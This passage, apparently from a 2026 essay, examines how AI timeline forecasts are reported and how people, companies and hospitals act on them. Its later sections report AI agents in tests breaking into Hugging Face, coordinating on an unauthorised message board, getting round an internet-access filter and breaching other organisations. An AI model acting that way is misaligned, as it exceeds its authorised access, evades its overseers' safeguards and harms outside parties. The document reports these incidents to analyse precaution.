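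Headlines can include a forecast's probability. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, a Japanese report on Paul Christiano's forecast, includes in its headline his estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. The article adds that he was assuming the current pace continues. The headline is still alarming, but readers can tell that he thinks superintelligence will probably take longer.

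Scenarios change even more than forecasts do when they are reported. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model how three paths for AI would affect the American economy by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios illustrate how the model behaves, and the abstract gives none of them a probability. The headline of Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, comes from the extreme scenario, although the line beneath it mentions three levels of disruption.

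Readers can also confuse two claims that have different dates. NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable* reports that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, thinks AI able to match the best human experts in almost every field could be 15 months away. He also thinks nearly everyone will eventually become unemployable, but the article explains that he expects a considerable gap between the two, partly because there are not yet enough robots. Someone who remembers only the headline and the number could conclude that nearly everyone will be unemployable in 15 months.

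### How a date turns into a deadline

In late November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence is arriving and that humanity's actions "over the next year" will have great consequences. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported this alongside a recent warning from Geoffrey Hinton that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari replied to Wang that "it can't wait until 2027", then less than six weeks away.

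A deadline for acting depends on when superintelligence will arrive, how long the response takes, and how much risk people will accept. None of these statements includes an arrival date. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a dangerous system will exist by the middle of 2028 and a 50% chance by 2035. If a law takes 18 months to pass and bring into force, and legislators want it in force before the risk goes above 10%, they must start by the end of 2026. The forecaster could then truthfully say that they have to start now, even though her median is more than eight years away.

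We can't work out Hinton's timeline from his deadline. He might expect superintelligence very soon, or he might think that Congress is slow and that a modest risk is already too much. His listeners are likely to assume that he expects superintelligence very soon.

Deadlines are also harder to test than arrival dates. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI visibly takes over from the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer make a difference. The point of no return could come much earlier and might not be visible when it does. If Hinton's year runs out and life seems normal, people could say either that he was wrong or that it is already too late and we haven't noticed.

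In response to the METR report, Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". Readers asked what he meant. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. The two meanings call for very different levels of alarm. Lifland also said that his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) had moved from about 2030 to 2027, which is much more informative because people can check it.

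A deadline doesn't determine what people should do before it. Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders wants both, plus a national moratorium on data centres. In September, two months before METR's report, he had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, so the November forecasts were a new argument for a policy he already supported. Wang asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian's complaint is fair because Wang runs one of the few laboratories that could act on his warning without waiting for Congress.

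### Relying on other people's alarm

In November, people could only partly check the alarming claims, whether by looking at the evidence themselves or by reading an independent account, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. As 凤凰网 explains, a published curve supports the 1.9-fold rise in the speed at which Anthropic's benchmark scores improve. There is much less public evidence that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, the claim that makes a feedback loop seem close.

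People who can't inspect the evidence tend to look at who is frightened. Kokotajlo announced the new forecast with the words "I am scared, sad, and angry", which were repeated at least as widely as his numbers. When 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, republished Christiano's November lectures, it called him one of AI's most careful thinkers, and the host, Rob Wiblin, vouched for his calibration. Twyman, a blogger who had watched Christiano's interview, admits in *Why Humans Should Remain in the Loop* to not being an AI expert but claims to be able to "size up a man's tone", and asks whether Christiano strikes readers as an alarmist. The same post says Christiano believes that most people will die from an AI-related event before the end of the decade. But Christiano's figures that autumn were for the risk that AI takes over, which he put at no more than about 50% even if companies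 build AI as fast as they can.

Trusting an expert's alarm is often sensible, but each additional alarmed expert adds less evidence if they are reacting to one another or to the same source. Much of November's alarm went back to METR's report, so the growing number of alarmed experts was weaker evidence than it appeared. Mowshowitz thinks many of them were late in reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress, and he asks whether they really needed METR's staff to confirm it. That is a little unfair, since companies have reasons to exaggerate and METR takes no money from AI companies.

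METR has its own ties to the industry. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project. The co-author declined. METR disclosed the offer and now requires staff in that position to withdraw from the work. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. This is a reason to want the data itself, though none of it suggests that METR got its numbers wrong.

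OpenAI published richer data about its own research later in November. On a measure similar to METR's main one, it found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. Ajeya Cotra, one of the most alarmed people at METR, agrees with the sceptics that far more concrete, higher-quality evidence would help most.

### Old delays reported as news

Stories about timelines moving later can also mislead. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had revised his dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was one of the milder versions. In Croatia, Bug.hr's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* said that he had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind.

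The headline of tportal's article *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* says that Kokotajlo warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then moved the deadline, but he had not predicted that the world would end by 2027. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with colleagues, has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. In the version in which AI kills everyone, the article explains, it does so in the middle of 2030. The press had attached the end of humanity to 2027, the year in which AI takes over its own development in the scenario. The article also quotes Kokotajlo as saying that his timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out, and had since become a little longer.

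On 12 October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated a story from January about Kokotajlo's forecast. The text gave the January date, but the headline was in the present tense. The article says that his median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2034. But his median was already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and 2034 was a date for superintelligence, as the article says further down. In January, his AGI median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. By October he had moved his forecast earlier again, and in August he had given even odds that a SAR would arrive before 2029.

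Someone who followed only the headlines would have seen him predict 2027, change to 2034 in January, change to 2034 again in October, and go back to 2027 four weeks later. They might reasonably conclude that he was making the dates up. His actual dates moved by two or three years in each direction, which is not much when the evidence is changing quickly. A false story about a delay reduces urgency at first, but it makes the next revision look larger and less trustworthy than it is.

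### Who benefits from urgency?

Many academics suspect that companies predict that AGI will arrive soon because it is good for business. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield in 2025 that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks warnings of danger serve the same purpose, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to run is asking everybody to depend on it. Gary Marcus, whom Voss quotes, calls claims of imminent AGI "marketing" by people who don't know the original definitions or are lowering the standard on purpose.

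Some of the people making these claims benefit from them. Predictions of AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware. Consultants also benefit. Six days after METR's report, Hinchcliffe (2026) used it in *The Looming Labor Cliff* to press executives and governments to make "urgent decisions" about work. His firm, Frontier, offers research to chief information officers. He may be entirely sincere, and we cannot tell from the article whether his firm believes what it says.

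It is much harder to show that someone chose a date for its effect. Demis Hassabis came closest to admitting this when he acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Tom's Guide reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 that October. The latest date in his range therefore moved about six years earlier in ten months. His admission was about his language, so it would be a guess to say that he also chose the dates for their effect.

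Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies that use them. AI company staff would then hold shorter timelines than academics even if everyone said exactly what they believed. This seems likely to explain much of the difference, though it doesn't show which group is right.

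The marketing theory also fits some of the most alarmed people badly. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and he has asked AI companies, including OpenAI, to pause some of the work that makes their models more capable. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. These are odd requests if the aim is to sell more AI. More plausibly, they want regulation, as they openly say. Alarm may also bring a nonprofit readers, recruits and donations. Ramez Naam, who thinks their forecasts are badly wrong, describes the forecasters as honest and "mission-oriented". He bases his case on data about how companies use AI, so showing that someone had a bad motive would not strengthen it.

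Motives may matter more for who gets heard. Gizmodo contrasted the AI leaders "with the loudest microphones", most of whom say superintelligence is imminent, with a panel of experts who expected much slower progress. A newspaper is more likely to report on a chief executive who expects superintelligence soon than on an economist who expects gradual change. The experts' caution also deserves some skepticism, since similar panels have recently underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise.

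### Does a nearer date worry the public?

When Korinek and colleagues surveyed adults in the United States, the median answers implied that by 2030 AI would raise GDP by 8% and reduce cognitive employment by 4%, which is close to the middle of the paper's three scenarios. But a survey like this can't show whether hearing a short timeline changes people's minds. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign people to hear different timelines.

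In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with about 2,400 American adults. Different groups read that very advanced AI was coming in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no date. The dates had small effects, and people given the nearer ones were not clearly more supportive of policies such as retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income.

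One explanation is that respondents didn't believe the nearer dates. A sentence in a survey also has much less influence than months of news coverage, and the experiment was run before the events of 2026. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that people will demand action as soon as they hear a predicted date.

The description of the danger may matter more than the date. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Present harms worried them more than catastrophe throughout. Hoes and Gilardi did not vary how soon the catastrophe would come, so their result supports warning people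 about AI in general but offers little evidence on whether to name a year.

### Should a warning include a year?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, disliked the title *AI 2027*. He thought it would attract attention but damage the team's credibility once 2027 came, along with the credibility of other people trying to warn the public. He has long wanted people to stop exchanging timelines altogether. Kokotajlo replied that his team had consulted Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication. Looking back, Kokotajlo thought *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been a better title.

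The title caused confusion. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a clarifying note that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. Six weeks later, Qubit published *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026). The Hungarian headline means that AI isn't developing fast enough and the end of the world must be postponed. This kind of mockery is the harm Yudkowsky had in mind, and it came a year before the date in the title.

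On the other hand, someone who really believes that disaster may be two years away seems to have a duty to say so, even if she thinks it less likely than not, just as a doctor should mention a 30% chance of a serious illness. Naming the year also lets others find out if she was wrong. A less specific title might have had far fewer readers. tportal notes that the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, alluded to the scenario in an interview within about two months of its release.

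A later year in the title would have matched the authors' medians better and left reporters in January less of a gap to write about. One defender of the title went a bit too far in arguing that the year hardly matters. The defender reasoned that if AI has plainly become extraordinary by the end of 2027, nobody will mind that the details were early, and if it hasn't, calling the paper *AI 2029* would not have saved the authors from ridicule.

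So far the damage looks limited. Ten months after the mockery, the Chinese press covered the same group's new forecast within two days. The METR report probably helped by giving journalists something to cite besides the group's own record. A second failure would be harder to recover from, because the group has now said the explosion will come in 2027 "after all".

A warning could also be mistaken for a failure even if it worked. If companies slow down because of it and no SAR arrives in 2027, newspapers could still report that the predicted catastrophe had been delayed again.

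## What have people and institutions done because of short timelines, and at what cost?

Some people have stopped saving, left university or changed careers because they think powerful AI is coming soon. Companies have cut jobs and ordered computing power for similar reasons. Only some of these decisions will be easy to reverse if AI comes later than expected. Short timelines are often only part of the reason for them.

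### Retirement and college funds

*Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Musk's view that AI will create so much wealth that retirement savings "won't matter". Few people seem ready to act on this. According to Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, about 94% of some 200 readers said they would keep to their savings plans. A website's readers aren't a representative sample, but with a majority this large, a widespread move away from saving is unlikely.

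By May 2023, Sharon and Anton Korinek had decided not to open a college savings plan for their children, then aged 8 and 6, according to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*. They expected AI to become smarter than most humans, so such a plan felt absurd to them. They spent some of the money on an extra, very expensive holiday. Sharon, who used to do financial work for private companies, had not gone back to an office job because she didn't see the point. Anton is an economist who studies AI and co-wrote the 2030 scenarios, which have mass unemployment at their extreme end.

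Their elder child turns 18 in about 2033, so nobody can yet say whether they were wrong. They can still change their minds, but doing so gets more expensive every year. If they had saved $500 a month from May 2023 and earned 5% a year, they would have had about $78,000 by May 2033. To reach the same sum starting in November 2026, they would need to save about $845 a month. Sharon's years away from work may be harder to recover, though it is difficult to know how much she would have worked anyway with two young children.

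Parents also gain less from not saving than it seems, because a college fund would still be useful if college became worthless. American parents can spend the money on something else if they pay income tax and a 10% penalty on the fund's growth, and a family that expects mass unemployment might be glad to have it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace that he wasn't paying into his 401(k), the standard American workplace pension. He was worried about catastrophes over a longer period, such as a war fought with AI, and wanted money he could get at quickly. That reasoning doesn't depend much on AI arriving soon.

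In November 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts about their finances. The table combines the accounts in Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

| Expert | Estimate of the danger | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity fundamentally changes course | Saves as much as he can |
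| Zvi Mowshowitz | Roughly 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for it |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has paid nothing in for about a decade |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, potentially within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades, 5% within a few years | Saves more than before |
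| Andreas Kirsch | A catastrophe on the scale of Covid quite likely within five years without adequate precautions | Has changed nothing |

Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic of the six, saves as much as he can. He says that even with a 0.1% chance of survival, he would prefer not to be poor if he does survive. His case for saving is stronger than the 0.1% suggests, because his 99.9% risk estimate covers a whole century and he could well reach retirement before anything happens.

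Gleave saves more because he fears that he won't be able to earn a living later. He has put some of his money into companies that should profit from AI, such as the chipmaker Micron, and keeps about half in broad share indexes. If AI turns out to be unimportant, he will lose money on the AI shares but have many more years of wages. His plan therefore works tolerably well whether or not his forecast is right, while having no savings would work badly if he could no longer earn a living.

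In Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares says he hasn't contributed to his retirement savings since he left Google about ten years ago, so the recent forecasts can't be why he stopped. If he had been acting on a three-year timeline, it would have run out about seven years ago. He seems instead to doubt that humanity has much of a future, which is compatible with many different timelines.

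People also disagree about how much to cut back on saving. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* (2025) suggests multiplying the amount you would normally save by the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time you retire. Someone who puts that chance at 50% would save half as much as usual.

The rule probably leads people to save too little, because they will need the money most if AI hasn't arrived. Reaching retirement with nothing is pretty bad, as a reply to *Rational retirement plans* points out, especially for someone used to spending all her income. Suppose a saver normally puts aside 15% of her income, and an extra dollar becomes worth an eighth as much to her whenever her spending doubles (economists call this a relative risk aversion of three). If she then learns there is a 50% chance she will never need the money, she should save about 12% under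 the standard model, not the 7.5% the rule gives.

Another forum post is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. A reply notes that American retirement accounts have advantages long before retirement. For example, means tests generally ignore them, and a 401(k) is protected if its owner loses a lawsuit. The Straits Times' *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement* says people may need to save more if AI goes well, since a cure for cancer would mean more years of retirement to pay for.

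### Leaving university

Joshua Clymer, a second-year mathematics and computer science student at Columbia, took a gap year in 2022. The next spring, he told Marketplace that he didn't think he would go back. He saw little point in spending two more years on a diploma. He thought there was a very high chance that AI would replace most jobs within two decades, and he wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help and the job still existed.

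Clymer's other reason, that AI safety needed people immediately, explains his decision much better than his two-decade timeline does. That timeline is not short, because someone who expects to work for twenty years can spend two of them on a degree and still have eighteen left. Clymer had also found a job at the Center for AI Safety, where his officemate had left Stanford because AI was developing so quickly.

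Landymore, in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, describes a case where the date mattered more. The student, Alice Blair, said she was concerned she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Briefly's summary of the story, published under the same title, also quotes an economic argument for leaving, which is that if AI is going to automate your career by 2030, every year at college means one year less of an already short career.

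That argument holds if the date is right. A student with two years of study left in 2025 could work for five years before 2030 if she left at once, or for three if she stayed. But if her career lasts 40 years, the two extra years matter little, and lacking a degree may hurt her throughout. One adviser in *How do I plan my life* strongly discourages almost anyone who wants an influential career from dropping out without an excellent alternative. The adviser suspects that a degree may become more valuable as a signal, because AI will make it harder for employers to use tests to tell applicants apart. Universities often let students return from leave, so someone who notices the mistake within a year or two can usually go back, though this becomes harder once she has children or a mortgage.

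Some people also rule out a PhD because they think it would take too long. They overlook how much a doctoral student can do before graduating, including research, teaching and organising other students. A better question is what the first two years are worth on their own.

Leaving a job can cost more than leaving a course. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) writes that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew public attention to AI safety. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. He may never recover that money, even if Anthropic's models turn out to be harmless. Krueger turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry. He has also chosen not to have children, which he might not be able to reverse in ten years.

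Others with similar fears have decided differently about children. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, an online discussion from about 2022, a young Indian doctor expected to be dead by his forties but still intended to marry and have children. He thought a short life would be worth living. Another participant had got back together with a partner of about ten years, and someone else had asked out a few crushes, which "worked out well". One participant was about 30% more anxious, and had stopped worrying about dying in a car crash. In a separate discussion, a parent described spending two-thirds of the time in San Francisco, away from a wife and child in Boston. The family can't get that time back if AI comes late. With the 30-year timelines of 2019, the parent would have looked to settle in Boston.

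These are individual stories, mostly from people who had chosen to discuss AI timelines with strangers. They show what such beliefs can lead people to do, but not how often this happens. The participants also meant different things by "soon", and several were thinking of ten or twenty years.

Donors who expect AI soon have a reason to spend faster, since a grant made in 2032 might come too late. One participant in the 2022 discussion had become more generous because he thought there was a decent chance he would be dead in ten years. The doctor had instead dropped his plans to give, because billions were already going to AI safety and related causes. A donor who spends everything by 2028 will have nothing left to give if AI takes until the 2040s, when researchers may know much better what to fund. Spending a bit more each year would preserve most of the ability to give then.

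### How many students have changed their plans?

Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 American students in October 2025. Sixteen per cent said they had already changed their major or field of study because of AI, and 42% of bachelor's students and 56% of associate degree students had thought at least a fair amount about doing so. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that more men than women had considered changing (60% against 38%), and that the share was higher among students of technology (70%) and vocational subjects (71%) than among students of business or the humanities (54% each).

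The participants came from an opt-in online panel, so the true share could differ somewhat. *‘AI-shaped economy’ now has students rethinking their majors* (Zalaznick, 2026) quotes Gallup as saying that AI is not yet the "primary driver" of such decisions. AI doesn't seem to be the main reason students consider leaving college either. In Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), a third of students had considered withdrawing in the past six months, most often because of stress and their mental health, followed closely by cost.

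Later surveys found similar or higher numbers. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) takes its title from a CNBC and SurveyMonkey survey that August. Scripps News' *College students fear AI 'job apocalypse'* reports a survey of 2,000 students in June and July. In that survey, which was paid for by Superhuman, a company that sells AI tools, 22% had changed their major and 12% had adjusted their career path, but they were responding to concerns about the job market generally. The surveys' questions differ too much to show whether the share of students changing their plans is growing.

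Students often have several reasons for changing course, and AI may be the easiest one to name. Good Times' *AI and Career Choices* looks at enrolment around Santa Cruz, California. At Cabrillo College, enrolment in fields such as business and medical assisting rose sharply in 2022, but ChatGPT only came out that November. At the University of California's Santa Cruz campus, computer game design kept growing despite seeming vulnerable to AI. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI has students rethinking their majors* that, nationally, enrolment in welding and construction programmes has risen while interest in computer science has fallen. Concern about AI could explain this shift, but so could a weak job market for programmers.

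The Gallup question was about the impact AI might have, with no date or milestone. A student could change from accounting to nursing because she expects fewer junior jobs in 2029, and still think AGI is fifty years away. She would have some evidence on her side. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But most students don't seem to expect their whole field to disappear. In a survey of 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, found that 84% thought AI was changing the jobs in their intended field, not eliminating them. (Dartmouth is very selective, so its students may have more reason than most to feel secure.)

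Students who change majors early usually waste a few courses, or perhaps need an extra term. So if AI's effects come late, most of these students will have lost little, unless they gave up a subject they were much better at.

### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Radiology is the best-tested case because Geoffrey Hinton gave specific advice with a deadline. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, in the version quoted in Careery's *Will AI Replace Radiologists?* (2026). He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he allowed ten years at most, and that limit has now passed.

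The same article gives the average American radiologist's pay in 2025 as $571,000. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in the 2026 match, the annual process that assigns new doctors to hospitals. That was 31 more than in 2025. Hospitals filled 97.6% of the places, a slightly smaller share than the year before.

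The number of training places is weak evidence that anyone judged Hinton to be wrong. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, says the number has been roughly flat for 30 years, despite record interest from students, because places depend on federal funding. RSNA also attributes the shortage of radiologists to early retirements and to an older, sicker population that needs more scans and more complex ones. Radiologists' high pay is better evidence, since hospitals would be unlikely to pay so much for people a machine could replace.

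If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and taken no new radiology trainees from 2017 onwards, the first missing class would have qualified in 2022, since radiologists train for about five years after medical school. With about 1,200 places a year, the country would now be short of five classes, or roughly 6,000 radiologists, in a profession of very roughly 40,000. If hospitals had noticed the mistake in 2026 and taken trainees again in 2027, the first of those would qualify in 2032, so undoing the decision would have taken more than fifteen years. By that year ten classes would be missing, or about 12,000 radiologists.

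Radiology already had little spare capacity. The American College of Radiology reports a projection that the workforce will be 20.9% larger in 2055 if radiologists keep leaving at the rate they have since Covid and the number of training places doesn't change. Demand is projected to grow by 17% for MRI scans and 25% for CT scans over the same period, so the shortage would remain about as bad as it is now. In June 2026 AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported on a job market study that cast doubt on whether there is a shortage. But even if there is no national shortage, losing 6,000 radiologists would have created one.

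If Hinton had been right, stopping radiology training would have saved trainees five years of preparing for a dying profession, though most could have retrained in another branch of medicine. His advice therefore risked a long shortage of doctors to avoid a much smaller loss, and it would have been bad advice even if he had thought his forecast 80% likely to be right.

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This partly supports his forecast, but not his advice to stop training radiologists. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for difficult decisions, so hospitals could still need many of them even if a machine read every scan better. His advice depended on a second forecast, about jobs, for which he never made a separate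 case.

A single student who took the advice in 2016 would have suffered far less than the hospitals, because she would probably have become another kind of specialist. The Indian doctor in the 2022 discussion was avoiding radiology for this reason and leaning towards work like psychiatry, where he thought patients would still want a human. He also avoided training that would take more than ten years. He is still a doctor, though he may have given up a well-paid career.

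### Cutting jobs for what AI might do

Employers have been readier than hospitals to act on what they expect from AI. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed about a thousand executives in December 2025 for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*. About a fifth said their organisations had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only around 2% said they had done so because of AI already in use. Some of these executives may have wanted to cut costs anyway, and preparing for AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. It is therefore hard to tell how many of the jobs were lost because of expectations about AI.

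Some companies have reversed staffing decisions they made because of AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it had largely stopped hiring. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again. In Australia, the Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The union said calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to call the roles redundant, and offered the staff their jobs back.

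Both companies believed that a system they already had could handle most customers' calls, a much more modest bet than one on AGI. They could have checked this by running the system alongside the staff for a few months. The bank reversed its decision cheaply because it found the mistake within weeks. A company that takes two years to reverse its decision will find that its former employees have other jobs and that some of what they knew about its customers has gone with them. If the AI does work, an employer that waited to cut staff loses only some months of wages.

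### Ordering computing power

Spending on data centres is by far the largest bet on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware count after the first quarter of 2026. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, citing Goldman Sachs, put all AI investment in the United States in 2026 at over $800 billion.

Not much of the spending on data centers depends on AGI arriving by a particular year. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet already rent out computing power, and Meta uses its own to run advertising and social networks. If AI improves slowly, they could still use or rent out many of these data centers, perhaps at disappointing prices. The buildings and power connections should remain useful for decades, but the chips lose value as soon as better ones come out.

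Companies like Anthropic are the most exposed to a wrong date because they have to promise years in advance to pay for computing power out of revenue they don't have yet. Dario Amodei explained the danger in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was around $10 billion. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order computing power to match. But if the growth came one year late, the company would have about $100 billion a year to pay a $1 trillion bill, and Amodei said that nothing could then save it from bankruptcy.

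The man who made this remark thought a "country of geniuses in a data center" might arrive within a year or so. He was confident enough to say so in public, but not to risk the company on the date. He also pointed out that the economy might take time to put the geniuses to use, so the company could go bankrupt even if he was right about the technology.

Amodei's caution also left Anthropic short of capacity. He said in May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold growth. At those rates, demand roughly tripled in three months instead of growing about 1.8 times, so by the end of March it was around 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. The company had to ration its capacity or find more at short notice, which is expensive and annoys customers but is survivable.

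### Why AI companies paused

In 2026, several AI companies held back training or a release, mostly after their own models had done something alarming rather than in response to short timelines. Such pauses are usually easy to undo, though a company may lose ground to competitors in the meantime.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. According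 to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it said it had stopped external hacking tests and had suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

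On one occasion, OpenAI acted before an incident forced it to. In early August it paused any internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level of hacking ability OpenAI calls "critical". The company was judging an existing model, so nobody had to predict when AI would automate research.

Forecasts have so far led to smaller commitments. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic committed itself to one of his three proposals, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. The proposals that would have slowed companies down required agreement from competitors or governments. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord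 on "super intelligence", which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so the companies gave up very little by signing it and can easily abandon it.

### What waiting cost

The break-in at Hugging Face also shows what can happen when a company waits for proof. Five months earlier, in February 2026, OpenAI had begun treating a new model as "High" risk for hacking as a precaution, so it had reason to expect its agents would soon be able to break into real systems. It still ran about 1,200 of them in a test that was supposed to isolate them from each other and from the internet. METR found that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

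OpenAI then had to pause anyway, contain the agents, investigate the break-in and rewrite its safety rules. A two-week delay in June to test the isolation properly would have set OpenAI back about as much as the pause in August did, and might have prevented the attack. In June, though, nobody knew which safeguard would fail, and a delay spent checking the wrong one would have achieved nothing. Still, the possibility that the next model would be a better hacker than the last was reason enough to test the isolation, whether superintelligence was one year away or thirty.

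The cases also differ in who bears the consequences. If the Korineks are wrong about college, they will bear most of the consequences themselves, although their children may bear some. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents and had to deal with the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

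## When is it right to act before a claim has been tested?

Someone who hears in late 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 can act on the claim or wait for better evidence. Her choice depends on how likely the claim is to be true, what she would gain by acting early, what she would lose if the claim proved false, and how much of the gain would be left once the evidence came in. Governments have the same problem. According to the law firm Wiggin, the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls it the "evidence dilemma": acting fast on limited evidence could hold back innovation, while waiting for enough evidence could mean acting too late.

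### A simple rule

Let p be the probability that the short timeline is true. Let B be the benefit of acting now if it is true, and C the loss from having acted if it is false. Doing nothing counts as zero. On average, acting now is worth

pB − (1 − p)C.

Now suppose a perfect test is coming, and waiting for it uses up a share d of the benefit. If the test shows that the short timeline is true, she acts late and gets (1 − d)B. If it shows the opposite, she does nothing and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

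p(1 − d)B.

The value of waiting is the second amount minus the first, or (1 − p)C − pdB. By waiting, she avoids a possible mistake but gives up part of a possible benefit. She should wait if pdB is less than (1 − p)C, and act now if it is more.

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and acting now gains 10 if it is true and loses 4 if it is false. The expected value of acting now is 5 − 2 = 3. Waiting for the test avoids the possible loss but reduces the gain. If waiting loses a fifth of the gain, its expected value is 4, so it is better to wait. If it loses three-fifths, its expected value is only 2, so it is better to act now. The two choices are equally good when waiting loses two-fifths of the gain.

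| Case | C | d | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, short wait | 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Perfect test, long wait | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Test wrong 20% of the time | 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
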